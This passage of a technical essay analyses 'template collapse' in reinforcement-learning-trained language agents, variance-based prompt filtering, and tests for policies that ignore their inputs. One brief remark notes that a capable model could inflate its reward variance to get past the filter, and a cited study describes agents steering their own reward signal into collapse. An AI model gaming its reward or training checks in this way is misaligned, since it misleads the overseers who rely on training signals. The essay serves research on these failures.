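The gradient ∇ log π(z | x) is the change to the model's parameters that would make attempt z more likely. As with GRPO, if every attempt earns the same reward, R − b(x) is always zero, so the task has no effect on the update.

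When the rewards differ only slightly, the effect is limited:

‖g_task(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) × √E[ ‖∇ log π(z | x)‖² ]

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors. Here, those sizes are the standard deviation of the rewards and a measure of how strongly the model's probabilities respond to its parameters.

Suppose the production line has a fault and the alarm has sounded, so the machine earns 0 for stopping and −10 for running. Training adjusts a single number, the log-odds of stopping after an alarm. If the machine stops with probability p, both sides of the bound equal 10p(1 − p). The task gradient is 2.5 when the machine stops half the time, but only 0.099 when it stops one time in 100.

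In practice, training estimates this gradient from a small group of attempts, such as 16. If the machine stops one time in 100, there is an 85% chance that it runs in all 16. Every attempt then earns −10, and the machine learns nothing from the group. A policy that is already close to constant can therefore stay nearly constant, even though responding to the alarm would earn much more.

Two other papers independently support this part of the explanation. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proved that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero when the standard deviation of its rewards is small. The proof also covers PPO, the older algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for most of their experiments. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) finds that reward variance controls the learning signal in algorithms that compare attempts within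 a group.

The update usually also includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model's probabilities close to those of the starting model, and an entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. Neither depends on the reward, so neither shrinks when all the attempts earn the same reward. If they contribute a gradient of size 0.1 in the production-line example, they make up about 4% of the total (the sum of the gradients' sizes) when the machine stops half the time, and 50% when it stops one time in 100.

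To measure this in real training, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance into six groups of equal size. The task gradient increased from each group to the next as reward variance rose, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus was about the same in all six. However, they describe the lowest group's task gradient inconsistently, in one place as nearly vanishing and in another as substantial but with almost no useful signal.

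They conclude that the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update on low-variance prompts. They argue that these two terms gradually reduce the differences between the agent's responses to different inputs, because both terms act the same way on every input.

### Do the penalties erase the input?

This last step is the weakest, because gradients of the same size can point in different directions. The entropy bonus, however, does push the policy towards the same behaviour for every input. For a machine with two actions, entropy is highest when the machine stops half the time whatever the sensor reading, so the policy is constant.

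The KL penalty, however, pulls the model back towards whatever the starting model did with each particular input. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) restates the known result that, with a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. If every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the exponential has no effect and the best policy is simply the starting model, with all of its dependence on the input. Wang and colleagues prove something similar in an appendix, where they show that a model that stays close enough to the starting model must also keep a similar level of mutual information.

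Suppose the starting machine stops after 50% of alarms and in 2% of quiet moments, and nothing it does affects its reward. With the KL penalty alone, it would keep these rates. Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight would raise the rate in quiet moments to 12.5% and leave the rate after alarms at 50%. A strong entropy bonus can therefore weaken the dependence on the input, but the KL penalty counteracts this. Wang and colleagues gave their entropy bonus a weight of only 0.001.

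Some of their own results also make the penalties an unlikely cause. In one comparison, estimated mutual information fell sharply in the ordinary run but remained stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation to prevent collapse. If these terms erased input dependence, strengthening them should have lowered mutual information further.

Random noise in the task gradient seems a more plausible cause. When attempts differ in reward mostly by luck, the updates push the model in arbitrary directions. Wang and colleagues prove that under purely random updates, the parameters' average squared distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps. This drift could damage the model's responses to its inputs even without any penalty.

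GRPO can amplify the noise because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 attempts earn 1.00 and one earns 0.99, the last gets an adjusted score of about −3.87, the same as if it had earned 0. The main experiments use PPO, which doesn't rescale each group this way, so this amplification can't explain their results, but the random drift could still occur.

### Training only on prompts with varied rewards

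Wang and colleagues' remedy works whichever explanation is right, as long as low-variance prompts do more harm than good. After the agent has made its attempts, a program ranks the prompts by reward variance. It keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total variance, and only these contribute to the update.

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent tries eight prompts 16 times each. It succeeds 8 times on each of the first two, 12 times on the third, once on the fourth and never on the rest. The reward variances are about 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.06 for the first four prompts and 0 for the others. The first three account for about 92% of the total, so the program discards the other five. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8.

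The table gives the highest success rate that each agent reached in training, without and with the filter.

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Mathematics | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1% → 21.1% | 70.9% → 67.9% | 91.2% → 92.4% | 95.7% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, PPO | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
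| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, PPO | 24.4% → 43.2% | 84.6% → 84.4% | 86.1% → 89.8% | 99.2% → 98.0% |

Across all the models and algorithms tested, the filter raised the peak success rate in 30 of 40 comparisons, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 2. A model that reads images had the largest gains, with its success rate on the image version of FrozenLake rising from 19.5% to 79%. Many of the other differences are only a percentage point or two, which could be chance on a test of 512 problems, but most of the gains on Sokoban are too large to be explained by chance.

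Filtering leaves fewer attempts to train on, which shortened each training step by 26% to 41% on Sokoban. It doesn't reduce the work of generating attempts, because the program must have their rewards before it can discard any. Filtering also changes what the agent trains for, because prompts that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails contribute little to training.

Some of the gain from filtering may come from correcting an inefficient set-up. With 8 prompts and 16 attempts at each, filtering raised Sokoban success from 15.6% to 23.6% in one set of runs. Trying 128 prompts once each, with no filter, also gave 23.6%, though each step took about a third longer. The best result was 27.4%, using the filter with 32 prompts and 4 attempts at each. The same set-up without the filter gave 24.2%.

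The filter can't help much if all the prompts have similar variances. On FrozenLake with GRPO, it lowered success by 3 points in one experiment and 5 in another. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the spread of the variances before training. In the 5-point case, the standard deviation of the variances was a third of their mean. In two Sokoban settings where the filter helped, the standard deviation was larger than the mean. Three settings aren't enough to establish a reliable rule.

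### Testing the causal claim

Wang and colleagues tested whether reward variance drives the effect by training four agents on Sokoban, each using only a quarter of the prompts at every step. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the agents' success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%, and the estimates of input dependence were 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73. The other settings were the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of prompts matters. But an agent given prompts with almost no differences in reward has little to learn from, so it would do badly regardless of the KL penalty and entropy bonus. Training on the lowest quarter with both switched off would test the full explanation more directly.

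Another experiment fits the explanation less well. Success on Sokoban was 44% after training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, 29% after training on the half with the lowest, and only 17% after training on all of them. If low-variance prompts cause the damage, training on them alone should have done worse than training on all the prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these settings, so the difference may be chance, but the same uncertainty applies to some of the gains.

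Success and input dependence can also move in opposite directions. One variant kept every prompt but only half of the attempts, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while estimated mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another experiment, discarding prompts by the length of the agent's output gave one of the highest estimates of input dependence and the lowest success rate.

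They also made FrozenLake more random and found that input dependence fell steadily, as their explanation predicts. But a good agent might also depend less on its input, because the less control it has over where it goes, the less it gains from studying the grid. If its moves were completely random, observing the grid would not help it at all. The filter's advantage also disappeared when 80% or more of the movement was random, probably because differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

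Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently tested a similar remedy in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*. They trained six small models on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, and selected prompts that each model had about a 50% chance of solving, where the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is highest. With the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one model and 0.8 on another, with no significant gain on the other four. The selection always produced more groups with both right and wrong answers, but the size of this increase didn't predict where accuracy would improve. Ordinary training with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same result.

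Singh and colleagues didn't measure whether the models' reasoning depended on the input, so their results don't show whether template collapse occurred. The results do suggest that a larger share of prompts with varied rewards isn't enough to improve learning, and that a designer should adjust the learning rate before crediting a filter with an improvement.

High reward variance can even be harmful if the agent can influence the signal that produces it. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents that earned extra reward for predictions, and found that lasting variance in this reward can help drive the agent into a permanent collapse. Random noise with the same variance slowed learning badly but didn't trap the agent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that a capable model could inflate its reward variance to get past the filter.

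Other researchers had already observed templated reasoning. *GTR* (2025) reported "thought collapse" in vision-language agents, including in larger models and longer training runs, and attributed this to rewards that depend only on the agent's final actions. Its remedy was to have another model correct the agent's reasoning during training. The finding supports the claim that the problem is real, but not the explanation based on reward variance.

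*Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning* does give that explanation, but it comes from the same group as *RAGEN-2*. *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) uses their term "template collapse" for agents that learn to ignore advice retrieved from past attempts. It argues that such advice rarely fits the agent's current situation. If so, ignoring it may be the right choice. No independent group appears to have repeated the main measurements yet.

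## Tests for a policy that ignores its inputs

An agent's reward and accuracy can look good even when it ignores its input, so a designer has to test for this directly. Some tests need only a description of the task, so the designer can run them before training, when mistakes are easiest to fix. Others need access to the training run or the trained agent.

### Drawing the task before training

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem that leaves out all the numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to work out which observations could matter to an agent that maximises a given reward. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B. Some nodes are decisions, some are rewards, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into a decision means that the agent sees that variable before it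 acts. The diagram for the production line has four arrows:

- fault → reading
- reading → action
- fault → reward
- action → reward

An observation is "material" if deleting its arrow into the decision would lower the best average reward the agent can get, which means its value of observation is above zero.

The drawing alone can sometimes prove that an observation isn't material. To test an observation, list every path between it and the reward, ignoring which way the arrows point. Then treat the agent's action and its other observations as known. A known variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless both of the path's arrows point into it. An unknown variable leaves the path open, again unless both arrows point into it, in which case it blocks the path as long as everything it affects is unknown too. If every path is blocked, the observation is worthless, whatever the probabilities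 and rewards. In symbols, an observation X is worthless if

X ⊥ U_D | (Pa_D ∪ {D}) \ {X}

where D is the decision, Pa_D is everything the agent observes, U_D is the set of rewards that the decision can affect, and ⊥ means that every path is blocked. The rule goes back to Fagiuoli and Zaffalon (1998).

On the production line, two paths connect the reading to the reward. One runs through the action, and knowing the action blocks it. The other runs back to the fault and then to the reward, and it is open because the agent doesn't see the fault. The reading could therefore help the agent get more reward.

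When the supervisor scores each moment by whether the line is moving, there is no arrow from fault to reward, and the only remaining path between them runs through the action. The reading is therefore worthless whatever scores the supervisor gives, which is why no pair of scores worked in that example. A bonus for every fault-free moment also fails, because the rule counts only rewards that the decision can affect.

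The diagram is worth drawing twice, once with the intended objective and once with the stated reward. If the sensor reading could matter under the intended objective but not under the stated reward, adjusting the reward's numbers won't help, and the reward must also depend on something else.

The same method can show whether an extra input would be useful. A second sensor with its own connection to the fault could be, but a display that copies the first sensor's reading is useless to an agent that already sees that reading, because the display is connected to the fault only through the reading.

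An agent can also respond to something it never sees. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. The diagram assumes that the school affects the student's education and therefore their grade, while gender affects neither, so only the school is useful to the predictor. Race affects which school a student attends, so a predictor that uses the school may also respond to race. Everitt and colleagues prove a rule for this too, which starts by deleting the arrows from worthless observations into the decision. If no chain of arrows then leads from a variable to the decision, at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to that variable. A designer who wants a machine to respond to faults should check that such a chain leads from the faults to the decision.

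### What a passing diagram shows

Everitt and colleagues also prove that the rule for observations is complete, meaning that whenever a path stays open, some choice of probabilities and rewards that fits the diagram makes the observation valuable. On the production line, for example, suppose faults occur half the time, the sensor is perfect, and the agent earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. It then earns 1 on average with the reading and 0.5 without it. The general case is harder to prove, because an open path means only that the reward may depend on the observation, not that knowing it would lead to a better decision. Everitt and colleagues prove it by showing how to construct an example for any diagram with an open path.

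A diagram that passes the test therefore shows that some reward with that structure makes the reading valuable, but not that the designer's reward does. The production line has the same diagram whether the penalty for a needless stop is 1 or 5. With a 90% accurate sensor and a penalty of 10 for a missed fault, the reading is worth 0.355 when the penalty for a needless stop is 1 and nothing when it is 5.

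Similarly, a supervisor who notices 1% of missed faults has the same diagram as one who notices 10%, though in the earlier example only the second would get the machine to stop for faults. When a written description reveals the answer to a question about an image, the path from the image to the answer also stays open, even if the image adds almost nothing to the description.

The result also depends on whether the diagram is correct. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that one variable doesn't directly affect another, and if that assumption is wrong, a useful reading can look worthless. An unnecessary arrow can only make the test less informative.

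Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers a single decision, but a real production line involves many, and a reading may affect later decisions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, takes a step towards a complete rule for several decisions. He shows that an observation can have value in many diagrams where the strongest existing rule can't prove it worthless.

### Varying the sensor's quality

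Once the designer has some numbers, they can calculate the best policy for a range of sensor accuracies and record where it becomes constant. On the production line, a machine that always runs has an average penalty of pL, and one that always stops has an average penalty of (1 − p)c. Following a sensor with accuracy q costs (1 − q)(pL + (1 − p)c). For any q of at least one half, the value of observation is therefore

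V(q) = max( 0, min(pL, (1 − p)c) − (1 − q)(pL + (1 − p)c) )

The table compares the intended penalties (1 for a needless stop and 10 for a missed fault) with the misspecified ones (5 and 10) when faults occur 5% of the time. The last column shows the extra penalty, measured by the intended values, from using the policy that is best under the misspecified penalties instead of the one that is best under the intended penalties.

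| Sensor accuracy q | Best policy, intended penalties | Best policy, stated penalties | Avoidable cost per moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always run | Always run | 0 |
| 0.7 | Follow the sensor | Always run | 0.065 |
| 0.8 | Follow the sensor | Always run | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | Follow the sensor | Always run | 0.355 |
| 0.91 | Follow the sensor | Follow the sensor | 0 |
| 0.99 | Follow the sensor | Follow the sensor | 0 |

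The avoidable loss peaks at about 0.36 when the sensor's accuracy is just below 0.905, the point above which following the sensor is the better policy under the stated penalties. A designer who tested only a very poor sensor and a very good one would find nothing wrong.

The designer should vary their other guesses too. Under the stated penalties, the sensor has to be more than 82% accurate to be worth following if faults occur 10% of the time, and more than 96% accurate if they occur 2% of the time.

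For many tasks, nobody can calculate the best policy. The designer can instead add different amounts of noise to a simulated sensor and train a new agent at each level. This can also reveal which penalties the agents are really responding to. If they always run when the sensor's accuracy is below q* and follow it when the accuracy is above q*, then

c/L = p q* / ((1 − p)(1 − q*))

With faults 5% of the time and q* at 0.905, the penalty for a needless stop is half the penalty for a missed fault. A designer who thinks a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless stop would see that the penalties are wrong. Each agent has to train with the noise it will be tested on, because adding noise after training shows only how a policy learned under different conditions performs.

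The calculated version of this test has two main weaknesses. It assumes that one number can describe the sensor, but a real sensor may detect some faults reliably and miss others every time. It also finds the best policy, but training may not reach that policy, as template collapse in Wang and colleagues' agents showed.

### Scoring reasoning against every prompt

Wang and colleagues watched for this during training by estimating the mutual information between prompts and reasoning. Suppose a batch has P prompts, and the agent writes G pieces of reasoning for each. Let Z_ik be the kth piece written for prompt X_i. For every prompt X_j in the batch, the model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same text:

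L(i, k, j) = log p(Z_ik | X_j)

One measure is retrieval accuracy, the share of pieces of reasoning for which the true prompt scores highest among the P prompts in the batch. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the prompt, the true prompt scores highest only by chance, 1/P of the time. Chance is about 1.6% with 64 prompts and 12.5% with the 8 prompts used in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, so anyone comparing two retrieval accuracies has to check the batch sizes.

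Another measure uses the size of the true prompt's advantage:

Î = average over i and k of [ log p(Z_ik | X_i) − log( (1/P) Σ_j p(Z_ik | X_j) ) ]

In the earlier puzzle with four starting positions, each with two sentences of its own, Î is 2 bits for an agent that uses only its position's sentences and zero for one that picks from all eight regardless of position.

Retrieval accuracy and mutual information can give quite different impressions of a partial collapse. Suppose the agent uses the sentences specific to its position half the time and picks at random from all eight the other half. Retrieval accuracy is then 62.5%, well above the chance level of 25%, but the mutual information has fallen from 2 bits to about 0.45. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of the reasoning comes from a template unrelated to the prompt, the mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its earlier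 value. In this example α is 0.5, so the bound is 1 bit, more than twice the actual value.

Î can't be higher than log P, because the true prompt has weight 1/P in the average it is compared with. The limit is 3 bits for 8 prompts and 6 bits for 64. If a small batch contains only one problem of each broad type, the estimate therefore can't distinguish reasoning that fits only that problem from reasoning that fits the whole type.

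Wang and colleagues mainly use a version of Î that also divides by the length of the reasoning. With 8 prompts, a 300-token piece of reasoning can score at most 0.01 bits per token, while a 100-token piece can score up to 0.03. Since reasoning often gets shorter during training, the score per token can rise even if the reasoning contains no more information about the prompt. They then divide by a running standard deviation, which doesn't necessarily correct for this. Retrieval accuracy and a version of Î that they calculate for whole pieces of reasoning don't have this problem.

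The best of these estimates predicted final performance better than entropy did (a rank correlation of +0.39, against −0.11 to −0.14), but it explains only about 15% of the variation in rank. In one set of Sokoban runs, the most successful agent solved 45% of its puzzles, although the model could match only 36% of its reasoning to the right prompt. An agent trained without filtering solved 17%, although the model matched 54% of its reasoning. The estimate is probably more useful for spotting a sudden drop within one run than for choosing between runs.

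The test needs no outside model, but it needs many scores. A batch of 8 prompts with 16 attempts each requires 1,024, and a batch of 64 prompts with 2 attempts each requires 8,192. Wang and colleagues warn that these estimates equal the true mutual information only if the scoring model assigns the same probabilities as the agent that wrote the reasoning.

An agent can score well on retrieval accuracy without using its input to choose its actions. If it first copied out the prompt, its accuracy would be nearly perfect even if it then did the same thing every time. The designer can test whether the actions depend on the input by measuring the mutual information between them. On the production line, a machine that follows a 90% accurate sensor stops 14% of the time, and its actions carry about 0.58 bits of information about the readings, compared with zero for a machine that always runs.

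Even this can mislead if the input contains more than the alarm. Suppose the machine also receives the time and stops every tenth minute. Its actions then carry about 0.47 bits of information about its whole input but none about the alarm. The designer has to choose which part of the input should matter and measure how much the actions depend on it.

### Removing or shuffling the input

With a finished agent, the obvious test is to take the input away and see how much worse it performs. The simplest summary is accuracy without the input divided by accuracy with it. But this gives the agent credit for guessing, so Ye and colleagues subtract chance from both figures to get what they call blind retention:

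(blind accuracy − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

For multiple-choice questions, chance is one divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions. For open-ended questions, it is set to zero. A retention of 1 means removing the images makes no difference, and 0 means the model does no better than chance without them.

The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model before any further training.

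| Test | With images | Without images | Chance | Raw ratio | Blind retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| HallusionBench, scored as yes-or-no | 59.8% | 47.5% | 50% | 0.79 | −0.26 |
| HallusionBench, scored as open-ended | 59.8% | 47.5% | 0% | 0.79 | 0.79 |

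After correction for guessing, BLINK, a test of visual perception, appears to depend on images more than MathVerse does. The 95% intervals for the corrected ratio are 0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK and 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse, so they don't overlap. By the raw ratio, both tests appear to depend on images about equally little, but BLINK's questions have fewer options on average, so guessing explains most of what the model scores on it without images.

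Retention can depend heavily on the assumed chance level, as the HallusionBench rows show. It is also uninformative when the model does badly with the input. Gemma-3 answered only 13.5% of one set of multiple-choice questions correctly with images, below the chance level of 26.8%, so its retention is undefined. InternVL3-9B scored just above chance on the same questions, and the interval for its retention runs from about −18 to 6.5.

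When some answers are correct more often than others, the accuracy of the best constant answer is a better baseline for detecting a constant policy than one divided by the number of options. Suppose the answer to 70% of a test's yes-or-no questions is "yes", and a model gets 90% right with images and 70% right without them by always answering "yes". Its blind retention, the share of its above-baseline accuracy that remains without images, is 0.5 if the baseline is 50%. If the baseline is the 70% that always answering "yes" achieves, its retention is zero, because all of its accuracy above 70% comes from the images.

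Lower retention doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses images better, either. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, training only on coordinate plots lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's retention from 0.37 to 0.22. But its accuracy with images also fell, from 68.2% to 53.2%, so it had become worse at the questions with or without images.

The result also depends on how the designer removes the input, because the replacement may be unlike anything the agent saw in training. On the geometry problems, the untrained 3B model scored 9.0% with a grey canvas and 6.8% with no image. A production-line machine that has always ignored its alarm might still stop when its sensor is unplugged, because it treats a missing signal as an emergency.

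The opposite error can occur if the machine treats an unplugged sensor as a quiet one. A machine that follows a 90% accurate sensor takes the right action 90% of the time. With the sensor unplugged, it always runs, which is right 95% of the time, so the sensor seems harmful when the test measures accuracy. But unplugging it raises the loss under the intended objective from 0.145 to 0.5. The designer should therefore score this test by the intended objective wherever possible.

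Shuffling avoids some of these problems by giving the agent a real reading from a different moment. Each reading is familiar, and alarms are as common as before, but the readings no longer carry information about the current state of the line. A machine that follows the 90% accurate sensor would change its action in about 24% of moments, and its average cost would rise from 0.145 to about 0.56. A machine that always runs would be unaffected. Shuffling works less well when parts of the input belong together. If the question is about the coordinates of point K8 and the shuffled plot has no K8, the input is again unlike those the model trained on.

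### Changing one relevant fact

Paired inputs, such as Ye and colleagues' plots, keep everything realistic and change only one fact, so that the correct answer changes too. The rule that both answers must be right also appears in two earlier tests, MMVP and NaturalBench. If C_a(j) is 1 when the model answers version a of pair j correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and C_b(j) is the same for version b, the score over N pairs is

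(1/N) Σ C_a(j) × C_b(j)

A deterministic policy that ignores the changed input always scores zero. The rest of the input is the same in both versions, so the policy gives both the same answer. The two versions have no correct answer in common, so that answer is wrong for at least one of them. At least one of the two factors is therefore zero, which makes their product zero. This holds for every pair, so the total is zero.

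This test works only if the policy is deterministic. A production-line machine that ignored its sensor and stopped at random half the time would pass a quarter of its pairs by luck. A designer testing a language model can make its choice of words deterministic.

The proof also guarantees that a model scores zero when both images are missing, so only the score with images is informative. On Ye and colleagues' pairs of plots with named points, Gemma-3 scored 33% and InternVL3-9B scored 68%, so each model must use the images for at least that share of the pairs.

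To test the production-line machine, the designer could replay one moment twice, once with an alarm and once with silence, keeping the time, speed and product the same. A machine that always runs would fail every pair. A machine that stops only for loud alarms would pass a pair with a loud alarm and fail one with a soft alarm, so the pairs should cover every distinction the designer wants the machine to make.

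A score above zero shows that a deterministic model responds to some difference between the versions, but it may not be the difference the designer had in mind, because editing an image can leave other traces. For their training experiments, Ye and colleagues checked whether four simple classifiers could tell the original plots from the edited ones using image features, image statistics or file details. The classifiers did little better than chance on the plots used for the main result. Ye and colleagues point out that the edits could still have left traces these classifiers missed.

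The designer can also use pairs in which something irrelevant changes and the correct answer stays the same. These pairs catch a model that responds to the wrong feature, but a policy that always gives the same answer passes every pair for which that answer is correct. They are therefore useful only alongside pairs whose correct answers differ.

A policy can score zero without being constant. A machine that stops on silence and runs on an alarm fails every pair, although it responds to the sensor. The pairs are also a fair test only if the two versions call for different actions. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, the intended action is to run in both cases, so no valid pair exists.

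Xiang and colleagues' physics problems offer a related test, because they move the same facts from text into an image that the model has to read. Of the problems each model solved as text, GPT-5.4 solved 65% when the whole problem was in an image, Claude 4.7 Opus solved 57%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78%. Part of the loss may be chance, at least for GPT-5.4, whose answers were randomly sampled. Running the text version again would show how many of the solved problems the model fails when the input hasn't changed.

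### Finding out what taught the skill

Tests on a finished agent can show that it uses its input, but not that it learned to do so in training, since it may have had the skill from the start. To find out, the designer can train a second agent blind and test both with the real input. The contribution of the input during training is then

accuracy after normal training − accuracy after blind training

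Both agents have to start from the same model and train on the same questions, with the same reward, for the same number of steps. Repeating the comparison helps rule out luck. In Ye and colleagues' four pairs of runs on coordinate plots, the difference between the agents had a standard deviation of only 1.9 percentage points across pairs.

Training a model without images can lead to the opposite conclusion from removing the images at test time. On the geometry problems, the models needed the diagrams to answer, but training without them still produced over half of the improvement.

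The two agents may differ in more than whether they learned to use the input. At the first step of training on coordinate plots, 58% to 67% of the normal runs' groups of answers to the main type of question contained both right and wrong answers, compared with 2% to 5% in the blind runs. The normal runs therefore had far more feedback they could learn from, which could also have taught them things that have little to do with images, such as which kinds of answer to give. The run with written descriptions is a check on this, because it had plenty of reward but improved much less.

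Blind training is less informative for an agent that starts with no skills. If a new production-line machine trained with its sensor stuck on "quiet", it would never receive an alarm signal during training, and its response to a later alarm would be arbitrary. Blind training works better as a control for a pretrained model that can already use the input to some extent. It also requires a second training run, which can be expensive for a large model.

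### Deciding whether a constant policy is a mistake

These behavioural tests cannot show that a constant policy is degenerate, because an agent gets the same results whether it ignores a poor sensor or a good one. The designer also needs to know whether the readings would help achieve the intended objective.

If the factory has records of readings and of faults discovered later, the designer can estimate p and q and calculate V(q) with the intended penalties. Alternatively, they can compare the policy with one that responds to the readings. With a 90% accurate sensor, a trial of 400 independent moments under each policy would usually be enough, since the reduction in penalties from obeying alarms would be about three times its standard error.

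If the trial policy does better, the constant policy was a mistake. If it doesn't, the constant policy may be right, but another responsive policy might still have done better. There are few others to try when there are only two readings and two actions, but too many to try them all when the inputs are images or text.

| Test | What the designer needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Causal influence diagram | The structure of the task and the reward | That a reading is worthless under every reward with that structure |
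| Varying the sensor's quality | The stated reward and a model or simulator of the task; the intended objective to judge the harm | At which accuracies the best policy is constant, and where that is a mistake |
| Scoring reasoning against every prompt | The model's probabilities during training | Whether the reasoning still depends on the prompt |
| Removing or shuffling the input | The finished agent and control of its input | How much its performance depends on the input |
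| Paired inputs | The finished agent and realistic pairs with different correct answers | That a deterministic agent responds to the difference between the versions |
| Blind-trained control | The starting model, the training data and the means to train twice | How much of the improvement required the input during training |
| Trial of a responsive policy | A way to measure the intended objective | That a constant policy is degenerate, if the trial policy does better |
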